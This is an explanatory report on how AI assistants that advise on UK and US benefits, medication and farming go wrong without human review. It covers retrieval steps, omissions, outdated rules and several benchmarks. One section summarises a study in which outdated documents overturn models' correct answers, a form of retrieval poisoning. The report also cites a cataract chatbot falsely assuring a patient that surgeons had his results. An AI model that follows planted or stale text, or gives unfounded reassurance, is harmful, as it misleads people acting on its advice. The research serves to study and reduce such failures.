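# The reliability of AI assistants that advise on benefits, medication and crops without a human check

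## What these assistants do and what a missing human check means

An AI assistant is a program that answers people's questions by text or voice. People now ask these programs questions they would once have asked a benefits adviser, a pharmacist or an agricultural extension agent (someone whose job is to advise farmers). Some act on the answer before any competent person has checked it.

In May 2026, 29 percent of US adults used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17 percent in June 2024, according to the health-policy research organisation KFF (2026). The UK government has opened GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers from official guidance, to users of its mobile app. Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access* lists benefits among the subjects most in demand during trials. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*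 (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five assistants for small farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar.

Suppose a woman in England who cares for her disabled mother and works part-time asks an assistant whether she can claim Carer's Allowance, the main UK benefit for unpaid carers. She takes home £210 a week after tax and National Insurance and pays £20 a week into a pension. Citizens Advice's *Carer's Allowance* lists conditions that include at least 35 hours of care a week, a qualifying disability benefit for the person receiving care, and earnings of no more than £204 a week after deductions. Carers UK's *Carer's Allowance and the earnings limit* explains, using the same figures, that half of any pension contribution is also deducted, so her earnings count as £200 and she passes the earnings test. An assistant that overlooks this deduction could wrongly tell her she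 earns too much. If she believes it, she forgoes £86.45 a week, which Carers UK's *Don't miss out* puts at £4,495.40 a year.

A wrong yes can cost a carer more. Nation.Cymru's *Estimated 25,000 unpaid carers to have debts cut or cancelled* reports that a carer who earns a penny over the limit loses the whole allowance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) then reclaims what it has paid. Wilson's *Unpaid carers’ benefit debts could be written off* reports that by February 2025 the DWP was seeking money from nearly 87,000 carers, some of whom owed thousands of pounds.

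A man asks an AI assistant whether he can take a prescription medicine with another he bought at the supermarket. A wrong answer can put him in hospital if the two interact badly, or leave him without a drug he needs if they don't. He may be the only person who sees the answer. In its March poll, KFF (2026) found that 58 percent of adults who had asked an AI tool about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, so about four in ten did not.

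A farmer finds insects on her beans and asks what she is allowed to spray. The answer depends partly on which products the regulator allows on beans, at what dose, and how many days before harvest. If she uses the wrong product, she wastes the money she spent on it and may lose the crop. Spraying the wrong dose or on the wrong date can harm her or whoever eats the beans.

### How an answer can be wrong

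A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text. It writes an answer piece by piece, predicting each piece from what came before. This process does not look up rules, so a model can give the wrong earnings limit for a benefit as fluently as the right one.

Developers who want to tie answers to a known set of documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software first fetches passages that seem relevant to the question, and the model then writes its answer from them. RAG gives developers more control over the model's sources, but Collis and colleagues warn that it "is not a full safety mechanism". The search can fetch the wrong passage, and the model can still add claims the passage does not support.

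A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that has no support in the sources or in reality. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from CataractBot, a GPT-4 assistant for cataract patients at an eye hospital in Bangalore. When a patient typed "Reports?", the assistant replied, with no basis, that the surgical team already had the patient's test results and would take all necessary precautions.

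An omission is a missing condition, warning or step that makes an otherwise true answer unsafe to act on. "The earnings limit is £204 a week" is true, and it would stop the carer above from claiming. The same sentence would mislead a man who earns £210 and pays a friend £60 a week to sit with his disabled brother while he works, because he may deduct the £60 from his earnings. He could not deduct it if he were paying a close relative.

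Omissions get less attention than hallucinations but may well be more common. Experts in the CataractBot study corrected 18 percent of the answers, and about three quarters of those corrections added information. The researchers counted only five hallucinations in 1,992 messages. Some of the additions filled gaps where the assistant had said it did not know, so not all the omissions were dangerous. Citizens Advice's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* describes a similar problem in the financial advice people get from LLMs, which it says lacks nuance.

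An answer can also be outdated, meaning it was correct under an earlier rule, label or price but no longer is. For example, £196 was the correct earnings limit until April 2026.

### Who receives the answer

General consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT take questions from anyone on any subject, and their answers may rest only on what the model learned in training. By OpenAI's own count, more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT healthcare questions every day (*AI as a Healthcare Ally*, 2026).

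Other assistants, such as GOV.UK Chat and CataractBot, answer the public from a fixed collection of documents. The hospital curates CataractBot's collection. Using a fixed collection limits the ways an answer can go wrong, and a reviewer can compare the answer with the documents.

Other tools are built for a professional, who reads the output and advises the person. The clearest British case is Caddy, which a local Citizens Advice charity in Greater Manchester built for its advisers. Having a professional read the output does not guarantee a check, however, because an adviser who asks the tool a question she can't answer herself is badly placed to notice a wrong answer.

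### Four ways to arrange a check

In the simplest arrangement, the assistant's reply goes straight to the person and nobody else ever reads it. Consumer chatbots usually work this way.

*Building Caddy* (2025), from SCVO, the membership body for Scottish charities, describes how a human check is built into the use of Caddy. When a client brings a problem to an adviser, the adviser puts a question to Caddy, which drafts a reply from sources such as GOV.UK and AdviserNet, Citizens Advice's reference library. A supervisor reviews the draft, and the adviser sees it and talks to the client only after it is approved. The developers' page, *Introducing Caddy*, limits the tool to settings where experienced staff can verify its responses.

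The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Caddy* reports that generating, validating and returning a message takes about four minutes. In early results from a randomised trial, 80 percent of drafts were rated good enough to pass on without revision. Roughly one in five needed some change, though supervisors may revise drafts to fix problems that would not have harmed anyone. SCVO also reports a plan to automate responses that prove consistently correct, so supervisors may not continue to check every response.

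CataractBot replies to the patient in about nine seconds, before a human has checked the answer, and marks the reply as unverified. For a medical question, the operating doctor then receives the question and answer and either confirms the answer or writes a correction, which the system sends to the patient. If the doctor does neither within three hours, the question also goes to a second doctor. Sachdeva and colleagues report that the hospital's seven experts verified about 92 percent of responses over 24 weeks.

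The remaining arrangement is for people to check a sample of conversations afterwards. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes specialists reading conversation logs and automatic monitoring that flags suspect exchanges for a person to review. Automatic filters, which are not a human check, also screen each reply before the user sees it. Sampling shows the developers what to repair, but it comes too late for someone who has already acted on a bad answer.

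A human check is a review by a competent person before the user acts. Systems with no review or only sampled review therefore operate without a human check, while Caddy has one. A review that takes place after the user receives the answer counts only if any correction arrives before the user acts. A carer who plans to fill in her claim form at the weekend can wait three hours for a correction, but three hours can be too long on the day before surgery, when CataractBot's users were most active.

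An assistant labelled "expert-in-the-loop" can still give answers that no expert has checked. *ASHABot* (2024) describes one such assistant, for community health workers in India. When it finds no answer in its documents, it abstains (declines to answer) and the system escalates the question (passes it on) to several nurse-midwives. The answers it does give go to the health worker unreviewed. The nurse-midwives therefore never see the mistakes in those answers, so for nearly every purpose in this report the assistant has no human check.

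### The expected loss

The harm to expect from wrong answers is a product of four quantities:

expected loss = N × e × a × L

N is the number of answers given over some period. The error rate e is the share of them that are materially wrong, meaning the error could change what the person does. a is the share of those wrong answers that people act on before anyone corrects them, and L is the average loss when they do.

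In an invented example, an assistant gives 100,000 answers about Carer's Allowance in a year, and 4% of them (4,000) are materially wrong. People act on a quarter of the wrong answers (1,000) and lose an average of £800 each. The expected loss is £800,000, or £8 per answer.

The arrangements above lower different terms of the product. A check before sending lowers e, while a check afterwards leaves e unchanged and lowers a by an amount that depends mostly on the reviewer's speed. Sampling lowers e for later users. Abstention lowers N, and usually e as well if the assistant declines the questions it would have got wrong.

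L must be averaged over the people who acted on wrong answers, who are unlikely to be typical. An assistant that handles simple cases well but makes mistakes on pension contributions and irregular pay will have a fairly low e, yet those mistakes will affect carers near the limit, who could lose the whole allowance. Averaging also obscures rare, severe harm, since one wrong answer about two medicines may kill someone even if most such answers do no harm.

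The number of questions, N, deserves more attention than it gets. Every day, 40 million people ask ChatGPT about their health. Even if each asked only one question, an error rate of one in a thousand would mean 40,000 wrong answers a day. This volume is also why there is so often no human check. Seven experts were enough to check CataractBot's answers because 318 people sent fewer than 2,000 messages in 24 weeks.

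### One wrong source, many people

Human advisers make mistakes too, but their mistakes are scattered. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that 1,000 carers in the same position each ask a different adviser, and that each adviser independently has a 4 percent chance of getting the point wrong. About 40 carers will get bad advice, and the count will usually lie between 28 and 52. Now suppose that all 1,000 ask one assistant, which answers from one document, and that the document has a 4 percent chance of being wrong on the point. The expected number who get bad advice is still 40, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

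The formula gives both cases the same expected loss, but it doesn't account for whether a second opinion would expose the error. If advisers err independently, a carer who asks a second one will probably hear a different answer and question the first, but if the error comes from a shared source, the second adviser will give the same answer and seem to confirm it.

The British benefits system has already produced this kind of failure without a language model. From April 2015 to September 2025, official guidance on averaging irregular earnings was unclear and did not accurately reflect the law, according to the April 2026 press release *Unpaid carers impacted by unclear guidance to have debts cancelled* from the Department for Work and Pensions. The department is now reviewing more than 200,000 cases and expects to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of around 25,000 carers. An assistant relying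 on the same guidance would have repeated the error and could have cited an official document to support it.

A single correction to a shared error repairs every later answer, but earlier answers are harder to put right. In most cases the DWP holds the information it needs to trace the carers concerned, but an assistant's operator may have no way to reach people who used it without giving a name. An LLM can also add scattered mistakes to those already in its source, and the source may contain contradictions. As CataractBot's document collection grew with the experts' corrections, Sachdeva and colleagues noticed conflicting recommendations from different doctors.

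### Compared with what?

It is tempting to measure an assistant against a careful expert with plenty of time. Few of its users have one to hand.

Without an AI assistant, people seeking advice on benefits may face a telephone queue or an overworked adviser, and officials make errors as well. *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, a parliamentary committee's release published by WiredGov, puts overpayments through official error at £1 billion in 2024-25 and underpayments at £1.2 billion. Farmers may have nobody to ask. Collis and colleagues cite sources from 2019 and 2012 for there being less than one extension agent per 750 farmers in India and per 1,000 in Kenya.

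The evidence on health is more mixed. Healthcare Dive reports, from OpenAI's figures, that about 7 in 10 health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours. Among American adults who had used AI for health in the past year, 19 percent told KFF that a major reason was the cost of seeing a provider, and 18 percent that a major reason was having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, based on a June 2026 survey, found that 22 percent of all adults use chatbots because the information costs little or nothing. But speed was the most common major reason in the KFF poll, at 65 percent, and many of these users could presumably have asked a pharmacist. Web search is also a poor baseline, because many search engines now put an AI-generated summary at the top of the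 page.

The size of the loss depends on what the assistant is compared with. If the carer would never have claimed without it, a wrong no leaves her where she already was, and the £4,495 is a missed gain. If she would otherwise have gone to Citizens Advice and heard about the pension deduction, the assistant has cost her the full amount. A wrong yes can leave her with a debt she would not have had if she had asked nobody. The farmer who buys the wrong spray on an assistant's advice is in the same position. So "better than nothing" is a fair defence of an unchecked assistant when its errors leave people where they were, but a much weaker one when its errors lead them to do something harmful they would not otherwise have done.

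## How an answer is assembled and where wrong or outdated details enter

Suppose the carer with the £20 pension contribution puts her question to an assistant that uses RAG to answer from official guidance. Whether she gets the right answer depends largely on earlier steps, in which developers collected documents, software cut them into passages, and an embedding model (explained below) turned each passage into a list of numbers. Once she asks, the system must fetch the right passages, write the answer and attach citations. Any of these steps can lose or distort the rule about pensions, and later steps can rarely restore it.

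### Preparing the documents

Developers first choose which documents to include in the collection. If none of them states a rule, the assistant can't retrieve it. A rule can be missing because it appears only in an office's staff manual, or because a council announced a scheme in a leaflet and never put it online. Official pages can also be wrong, as the DWP's guidance on irregular earnings was for a decade.

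When the documents don't contain the answer, an assistant may give a wrong one instead of saying that it doesn't know. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a RAG system of the kind companies use and sorted its mistakes into 16 types. In one example, the system was asked how much a company had raised in December 2018. The retrieved passages did not mention fundraising, but the system answered that the company had raised nothing. A benefits assistant making the same mistake could tell a student that he qualifies because the page does not mention students.

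Software then cuts each document into passages, often of a few hundred words. This can separate a rule from its exception. If one passage ends with "The earnings limit is £204 a week" and the next begins with the deduction for pension contributions, a search may fetch only the first, and the assistant will tell the carer that £210 a week is over the limit.

Cuts also remove words that show what a passage is about. In another of Leung and colleagues' examples, the question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, but the passage with the answer referred only to "the country", so the search ranked it low. A passage from the middle of one state's benefits page may likewise never name the state. Developers can cut at headings and paragraph breaks, let neighbouring passages overlap slightly, and copy the page's title, scheme and region onto every passage. Larger passages keep more exceptions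 with their rules, but they also mix topics, which makes them harder to find and gives the model more irrelevant text to misuse.

An embedding model now converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts about similar things get similar lists. It converts the user's question in the same way. A common measure of closeness between a question q and a passage p is

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

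The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. A result closer to 1 means a closer match.

This score measures whether two texts are about the same thing, not whether the passage applies to the person asking. If two pages differ only in whether they give the earnings limit as £196 or £204, their vectors will be almost identical, and the search has little basis for preferring the current one. The same problem arises with two neighbouring states' pages on the same benefit.

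### Fetching the passages

One way around this is to store facts such as location in structured form and filter on them before comparing any text. Hasan, Cure and Sarkar (2026) tested this in *TRACE* on a directory of about 800 food pantries in Kansas, using 1,000 synthetic questions such as a request for pantries in Sedgwick County that require ID. The share of correct pantries among the top three fetched was 38 percent with a text-only index and 87 percent with location and opening hours in structured form.

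The final answers improved too. Averaged over 16 models, the recommendations met every stated condition for 88 percent of questions, up from 64 percent. The share of answers naming a pantry outside the directory fell from 10.5 to 2.1 percent. The test favors the method somewhat, because the researchers used the same sort of strict filter to determine the correct answers. Still, GPT-5.5 met the conditions in only 72 percent of cases with the text-only index, compared with 98 percent with the structured one, so a strong model did not make up for a poor search.

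Retrieval can also fail on questions with two parts. In Leung and colleagues' test, a system asked about the financing of two companies retrieved passages about only one of them. Someone who asks how a new job will affect both her carer's benefit and her help with rent could likewise get only half an answer. Many systems also use a second model to rerank the retrieved passages and pass on only the best. If it ranks the passage with the exception too low, the model that writes the answer never receives it.

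### Writing the prompt, the answer and the citations

The prompt combines the developer's instructions, the user's question and the fetched passages. If none of these names a place, the model may assume one. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, asked seven models about 60 topics, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Mandarin Chinese, without naming a country. In all seven, Chinese input more often produced answers about China, while English input more often produced answers that were about the United States, compared several countries or stayed generic. When told to give a single answer, the models committed to one country more often. Pooled across models, 74.5 percent of the English answers then adopted US rules and 53.3 percent of the Chinese answers adopted China's.

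Those prompts were short phrases, and real people often mention where they live, so wrong-country answers are probably less common in everyday use. But someone who has moved abroad and writes in her first language especially needs local rules explained. Wang and Suresh recommend that an assistant ask for the user's location or state which place its answer covers. The Kansas system asks for the location when a question contains no town, county or postcode.

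The model then writes the answer from the prompt and can mix up two sets of facts. Leung and colleagues' system did this with two defendants in a court judgment, attaching details of one defendant's case to the other's. If a prompt contains a passage about Carer's Allowance and one about a benefit with a savings limit, the model could make the same kind of error and wrongly tell the carer that her savings rule her out. The model can also make arithmetic errors, which is one reason some developers use a rule engine (ordinary program code that applies written rules) for calculations.

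A model can also reproduce the right text and misapply it. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI answers about public services, gives an example from Australia's Child Care Subsidy. The official page allows the subsidy for a child at secondary school who needs supervision and is either 13 or under, or 14 to 18 with a disability. GPT-5.4 was given the page and repeated both conditions correctly. It then selected "aged 13–18 years and needs supervision" as a correct option, which would admit a 16-year-old with no disability, and left out "13 years of age or under".

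Finally, the system attaches citations. Either the model marks which passage each sentence came from, or software matches sentences to passages afterwards. A citation can point to a real official page that does not support the sentence beside it. In the childcare case, the answer cited the right page but its reasoning was wrong, so a reader who checked only that the link worked would have missed the error. Software can compare each sentence with its cited passage before the answer goes out, but this check can also fail.

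### Which steps lose the most answers

Leung and colleagues put 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine through their system. An LLM judged 832 of the answers wrong, and software then assigned each error to a stage. The researchers also checked a sample by hand and confirmed 377 errors. After looking at the results, they changed the system to cut documents at sentence boundaries and pass more passages to the model.

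| Stage | Errors before repairs (software's count) | Errors after repairs (software's count) | Share of the 377 errors checked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting into passages | 239 | 88 | 20% |
| Fetching | 262 | 130 | 43% |
| Reranking | 59 | 28 | 12% |
| Writing the answer | 272 | 288 | 25% |
| Total | 832 | 534 | 100% |

The software and the human annotators agreed on the stage where an error arose only 58 percent of the time, and the annotators attributed errors to the search more often than the software did. By either count, most errors arose before the model began writing. Fabricated content, the error that gets the most public attention, was the main fault in 34 of the 832 cases.

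The repairs raised the share of correct answers from 73 to 83 percent, but errors at the writing stage rose slightly and fabrications there rose from 34 to 53. Presumably, some questions that had previously failed at the search stage now reached the model and failed there. The researchers deliberately left out faults in the documents themselves, so an answer taken faithfully from an outdated page would not appear in the table.

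### How small losses multiply

Suppose a developer measures four stages of a benefits assistant. The collection contains the right, current document for 97 percent of questions. The cut keeps the rule and its exceptions together for 95 percent, the search fetches the passage for 93 percent, and the model uses it correctly for 95 percent. If the stages fail independently, the share of answers that survive all four is

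0.97 × 0.95 × 0.93 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

Errors accumulate across the stages, so about 19 answers in 100 go wrong even though no single stage fails more than 7 times in 100. A model that never made a mistake would raise the share of correct answers only from about 81 to about 86 percent. Raising the search's success rate from 93 to 98 percent would help about as much.

A question that fails at one stage is more likely than others to fail at the next, so the stages are not independent. For example, a question about irregular pay and pension contributions is harder to match to a passage and also harder to answer from it. Suppose that 80 percent of questions are easy and never fail, while the other 20 percent are hard and get through the four stages at rates of 85, 75, 65 and 75 percent. The averages across all questions are still 97, 95, 93 and 95 percent. Overall, 86 percent of answers are correct,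 compared with 81 percent if the stages were independent. But only 31 percent of the hard questions are answered correctly, and the people asking them are often near a limit and have the most to lose.

With the same four averages, the overall share could be as low as 80 percent, if no question fails at more than one stage, or as high as 93 percent, if every question that fails at another stage also fails at the search. If a developer measures each stage only on the questions that got through the earlier ones, multiplying the rates gives the correct overall share, whether or not the failures are related.

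The product is also based on the assumption that a lost passage means a wrong answer. Sometimes the model already has the right rule from training, or a second search finds what the first one missed, so the true figure is higher than the product.

### When the assistant searches the web

Many consumer chatbots are search agents, which can search the web as they answer instead of relying on a fixed collection. This adds another way to fail, because the model may answer without searching. Liu and colleagues built CIVI, a set of 4,097 multiple-choice questions, to separate this failure from the others. The questions come from 576 official web pages in Canada, the United States and Australia, which cover public safety, economic affairs, health and social protection at national, state and local level. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions, and two researchers checked every one against its source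 page.

Each question has eight options, of which one or more are right, and an agent scores only if it picks exactly the right set. This is strict, but for someone deciding whether to claim a benefit, a missing condition may matter as much as a false one. Ten models that were current in spring 2026 took the test with the same search tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 78.3 percent, followed by GPT-5.4 with 72.9 percent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 came last with 45.5 percent. Five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7 percent on a sample of 150 questions, which is a demanding comparison because few people checking a benefit rule have that long.

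Average accuracy fell from 65.6 percent on national questions to 56.7 percent on local ones. The researchers suspect that local pages are scarce in the models' training data. Most of the models searched much more often on local questions, which fits that explanation.

To find out why answers were wrong, Liu and colleagues turned search off and gave each model the correct page for every question it had missed. If the model still answered wrongly, they counted a comprehension failure. If it answered correctly, they checked the log of its original attempt. Comprehension failures made up 2.3 to 4.8 percent of errors, depending on the model. On average across models, the model had never searched in 34.5 percent of failures and had searched without finding the source page in another 37.6 percent. In the remainder, roughly a quarter, it had found the page during the original attempt but still answered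 wrongly.

These shares probably make the models look slightly better at reading than they are. The method counts a search failure whenever the agent missed the one page the question came from, even if it found the same rule on another official page and misread it. The comprehension test also supplied only one relevant page, typically about 1,000 words, while a real prompt may contain several pages that compete or conflict.

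Searching more often does not guarantee a higher score. Gemini 3 Flash searched for only 13.5 percent of questions and scored 62.4 percent, while DeepSeek V3.2 searched for nearly all of them and scored 51.1 percent. Being able to reword a query and try again helped more, as agents that could do so scored 10 points higher on average than the same models without search. Searching once with the user's own words and pasting in the top three results added less than one point. That method drew on the open web, so the result does not show that it would fail on a small collection that experts maintain.

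The agents did not always cite official sources, either. On average, 63 to 71 percent of the web addresses they cited for a question belonged to a government responsible for the matter, depending on the model.

### How usable official guidance is to AI systems

An agent can only find what governments have published in a form it can reach. *RADAR*, a World Bank study (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026), measured this in 166 countries. In the part of the study about information, four models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek) held short conversations in English about 20 services, including unemployment benefits, maternity benefits and restocking medication. Two LLM judges scored the replies out of 10 for how specific, detailed and open about uncertainty they were, and for whether they gave a correct, working official source.

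The replies were specific and detailed almost everywhere, but their sourcing was clearly worse in poor countries than in rich ones. On a scale from 0 to 3, verifiable sourcing averaged 2.04 in high-income countries and 1.04 in low-income ones, while the other scores differed by 0.4 points or less. A person in a poor country therefore gets an answer that looks as complete as anyone else's but is more likely to come with a wrong or dead link, so she has less chance of catching an error by checking.

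RADAR does not measure how often the answers were wrong. The project could not establish the true rules for 20 services in 166 countries, so a correct answer without a source lost points. The judges agreed only moderately on individual replies, but they ranked the countries almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96.

In the other part of the study, AI agents tried to reach the online service for a birth certificate, stopping before any login. Every country scored lower on this than on information, by an average of 2.37 points out of 10. Saudi Arabia scored 8.73 for information and 3.61 for reaching the service. Jordan and colleagues point to pages that appear only after a browser has run a lot of code, unstable addresses, and security controls that block all automated visitors. They did not measure these features directly, and all the agents connected from the United States, so some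 sites may just have been blocking foreign traffic. When a page blocks the agent, the model can answer from memory instead, and the person seeking advice may see no sign that this happened.

Most remedies for poor information are ordinary good publishing practices. Jordan and colleagues recommend that each service have one stable, authoritative page for its jurisdiction that shows when it was last updated. Eligibility rules, fees and deadlines should appear on that page as plain text, not only in PDFs or old announcements. Labels that software can read also help.

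### When the model's memory and the passage disagree

In training, a model learns its own version of many rules. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three kinds of conflict: a passage may contradict what the model learned, two passages may contradict each other, or the model's own knowledge may be inconsistent, so that rewording a question changes the answer.

Recent models seem to follow the passage in most cases, though they do sometimes ignore it in favour of their memory, as developers often worry they will. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed five models a false sentence about a film, a book or a similar subject and then asked about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered in line with the false sentence 99.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 percent. When the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation, the figures dropped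 to 85.1 and 84.0 percent. The models were more likely to rely on their memory when the fact was well known than when it was obscure.

Trivia questions are a rough guide to how assistants handle benefit rules, but the pattern suggests where errors are likely. A model may have firmly memorized an old earnings limit that thousands of web pages repeated for a year. If the assistant gives that figure early in a conversation and then fetches the current page, it is more likely to keep repeating the old figure than if it had fetched the page first.

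If a model nearly always follows the passages it is given, its answers will usually be outdated when the passages are. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the correct answer had changed. When a model answered a question correctly on its own, they showed it a document based on the old official source. The outdated document overturned 30 percent of a Llama model's correct answers and 37 percent of a Qwen model's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66 and 75 percent. Many RAG systems include such an instruction to keep the model from making things up.

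Outdated documents can mislead stronger models too. GPT-5.5 answered most of the medical questions correctly without help, but adding one outdated document to each question overturned 74 of 83 correct answers. However, each test used only one document, and a real system would often fetch the current page as well.

An AI assistant can still answer wrongly when it retrieves the current version of a fact alongside an outdated one. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, which are now old, on facts that had changed in Wikipedia. Adding an outdated passage next to the current one lowered performance by at least 20 percent, even though the prompt gave today's date and the date of each document and told the model to prefer the latest information. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that competing versions make a model more fragile as the amount of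 retrieved text grows, but its evidence is thin. The number of correct answers fell by 10 out of 74 where an old version was present and by 3 out of 26 where it was not, nearly the same proportion.

Ahmed and colleagues found that telling a model when guidance stopped applying works better than giving it dates alone. In 50 of their cases, they showed the models the same old document twice, once with a question date before the rule changed and once with a date after it. The dates alone made little difference. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 cases and the largest Llama model in at least 47. Smaller models improved less. An assistant therefore benefits more from a passage that begins "This limit applied until April 2026" than from one that gives the date it was written.

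### Four delays behind an outdated answer

After the Carer's Allowance earnings limit rose from £196 to £204 in April 2026, an assistant could have kept giving the old figure for several reasons, each of which needs a different fix.

The rule can change before the official page does. Clinical guidelines are an extreme case; *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out that years can pass between revisions. The assistant's developers can't fix a late page, but they can give passages an expiry date. If a rate normally changes every April, its passage should expire then, and the assistant should decline to give a figure until someone confirms the new one. A page can also change before the rule does. A government may announce a new limit months before it takes effect, and an assistant that uses it immediately will be wrong until then. Publishers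 can prevent both errors by stating the date from which each rule applies.

The index is a copy of the source pages, so if the system rebuilds it once a month, its passages can be a month old. Software can check the source pages daily and re-index any that have changed. It must remove the old passages when it adds the new ones, and it must detect superseded pages that stay online at a different address. Adjusting the search to favour recent documents helps only a little. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, it reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, and only when the dates on the documents were accurate.

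Some questions depend on old rules. A carer disputing a debt from 2025, for example, needs the limit that applied in 2025. It is therefore safer to archive outdated passages than to delete them, marking each with the period in which it applied and searching the archive only when a question concerns an earlier period.

To save time and money, some systems store their answers to common questions and reuse them, so an answer can be outdated even when the index is current. If the assistant stored "The limit is £196" in March, it may repeat it in May after the index has been updated. The remedy is to record which passages each stored answer came from and delete the answer when any of them changes, with an expiry date in case a change is missed. Adding a correction next to the old text is not a reliable substitute. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports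 that, in tests of stored text that a model reuses, the model often repeated the outdated fact even when the correction was in the same prompt.

These delays add up. As an invented example, suppose the department updates its page two days after the limit changes, the system re-indexes the page every seven days, and it keeps stored answers for 30 days. An answer stored just before the re-indexing could still reach people 39 days after the change. If 100 people a day ask about the limit, up to 3,900 people would get the old figure.

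Any answer that a model gives from memory can also be outdated, because the world may have changed since its training data ended. This includes answers from a search agent that skips the search. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests without documents, all 12 models did well on medical guidance that had changed long ago. On recent changes, GPT-4o answered 76 percent of questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 87 percent. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a cancer drug, sacituzumab govitecan, which a European guideline stopped recommending for urothelial cancer in 2025 after its US approval for that disease was withdrawn. A model trained earlier could still recommend the drug and support this with evidence that was sound at the time, which makes the error harder to spot.

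Retraining is too slow to keep up with changes in benefit rates or drug approvals. Developers can instead give the model today's date and require it to search whenever the answer to a question changes over time, rather than letting it choose whether to search.

Even an up-to-date index may not help if the user's question contains an outdated rule. *STALE* (2026) tested whether AI agents could recognise when information they had stored about a user was out of date. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2 percent. Models that could identify the outdated information when asked about it directly still accepted it when a question was based on it. A carer who writes "I now earn £200, which is over the £196 limit, so how do I end my claim?" may get accurate instructions for giving up an allowance she is still entitled to. To prevent this, the system has to check the figures in her question as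 well as look up the answer.

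## Advice on benefit eligibility

Benefit rules make all of these steps harder. Whether a woman qualifies for help can depend on which county she lives in, whom she eats with, what she pays for childcare and when she posted a form, and she may not mention any of this when she asks.

### Why eligibility is hard to answer

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps people on low incomes in the United States buy food, and paid out roughly $95 billion in fiscal year 2025. The federal government funds the benefits, but the states run the programme, and ten of them delegate that work to counties or districts. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, a test of AI answers about SNAP, notes that income limits, work requirements and renewal dates vary from place to place, so the same family can qualify in one state but not in another.

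The definition of a household can also cause errors, because few people would think to tell an assistant whether they shop and cook with the people they live with. In SNAP, people who live together count as one household if they usually buy and prepare their food together. Two flatmates who shop and cook separately are two households, and one's wages don't affect the other's benefit. A married couple who live together count as one household even if they shop and cook separately.

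Deductions from income also interact. SNAP, roughly, subtracts childcare costs from a family's income, then subtracts whatever part of the rent exceeds half of what remains, and finally cuts the payment by 30 cents for every dollar left. Under these rules, an assistant that overlooks $100 of monthly childcare overstates the remaining income by $100 and therefore understates the rent deduction by $50. The countable income is then $150 too high and the payment $45 a month too low.

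Some benefits shrink gradually as income rises, so a small mistake about income causes a small mistake in the payment. Others, such as Carer's Allowance, stop entirely at a limit. The UK's Tax-Free Childcare scheme, which contributes up to £2,000 a year per child towards childcare in most cases, excludes any parent who expects an income above £100,000 after certain deductions. An approximate answer is no use to a parent near that limit, because a difference of one pound can decide whether they are eligible.

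The claimant must also act in time. When someone in a SNAP household starts a job, the household may have to report it within ten days in one state but only on its next periodic form in another. Renewals and appeals have deadlines too. If an assistant explains a rule correctly but leaves out the deadline, the claimant can still lose her benefit.

### What a wrong answer costs the claimant

People who are wrongly told they are ineligible often don't claim. The DWP will backdate Carer's Allowance by up to three months. If the carer with the pension contribution is wrongly told she doesn't qualify and discovers the mistake nine months later, she can recover about 13 weeks' money but loses the other 26 weeks, or £2,247.70. Nava, a company that works on digital services for US benefit programmes, estimates that over $228 billion a year goes unclaimed in the US even without AI errors. These errors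 are also the least likely to be discovered, because officials never see the missing claims.

Claimants also ask what they must report. If an assistant wrongly tells a woman that her extra hours at work don't affect her benefit, she won't report them and will be overpaid. She will probably have spent the money by the time the department reclaims it.

Some people lose benefits over paperwork while they still qualify. Propel, which makes an app for SNAP recipients, gives the examples of a missed periodic report, an unsigned form and a missing payslip. Sending the missing item late can be enough to restore the benefits. If an assistant tells someone in this position to start a new application instead, the process takes longer, and they may go without money for food in the meantime.

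A wrong answer can also lead someone to miss an appeal deadline. SNAP households in the US generally have 90 days to ask for a hearing, while a British claimant usually has one month to ask the DWP to reconsider. If an assistant gives the British claimant the American figure, or assures her that a wrong decision was right, she may not discover the mistake until the deadline has passed.

### A test on US food assistance

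Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published its benchmark in June 2026. Its team wrote 459 scenarios about common problems SNAP clients face, covering all 50 states and two territories, and SNAP policy experts validated the scenarios. Each scenario has about seven criteria for a reliable response, 2,931 in all. The published scores come from a random subset of 230.

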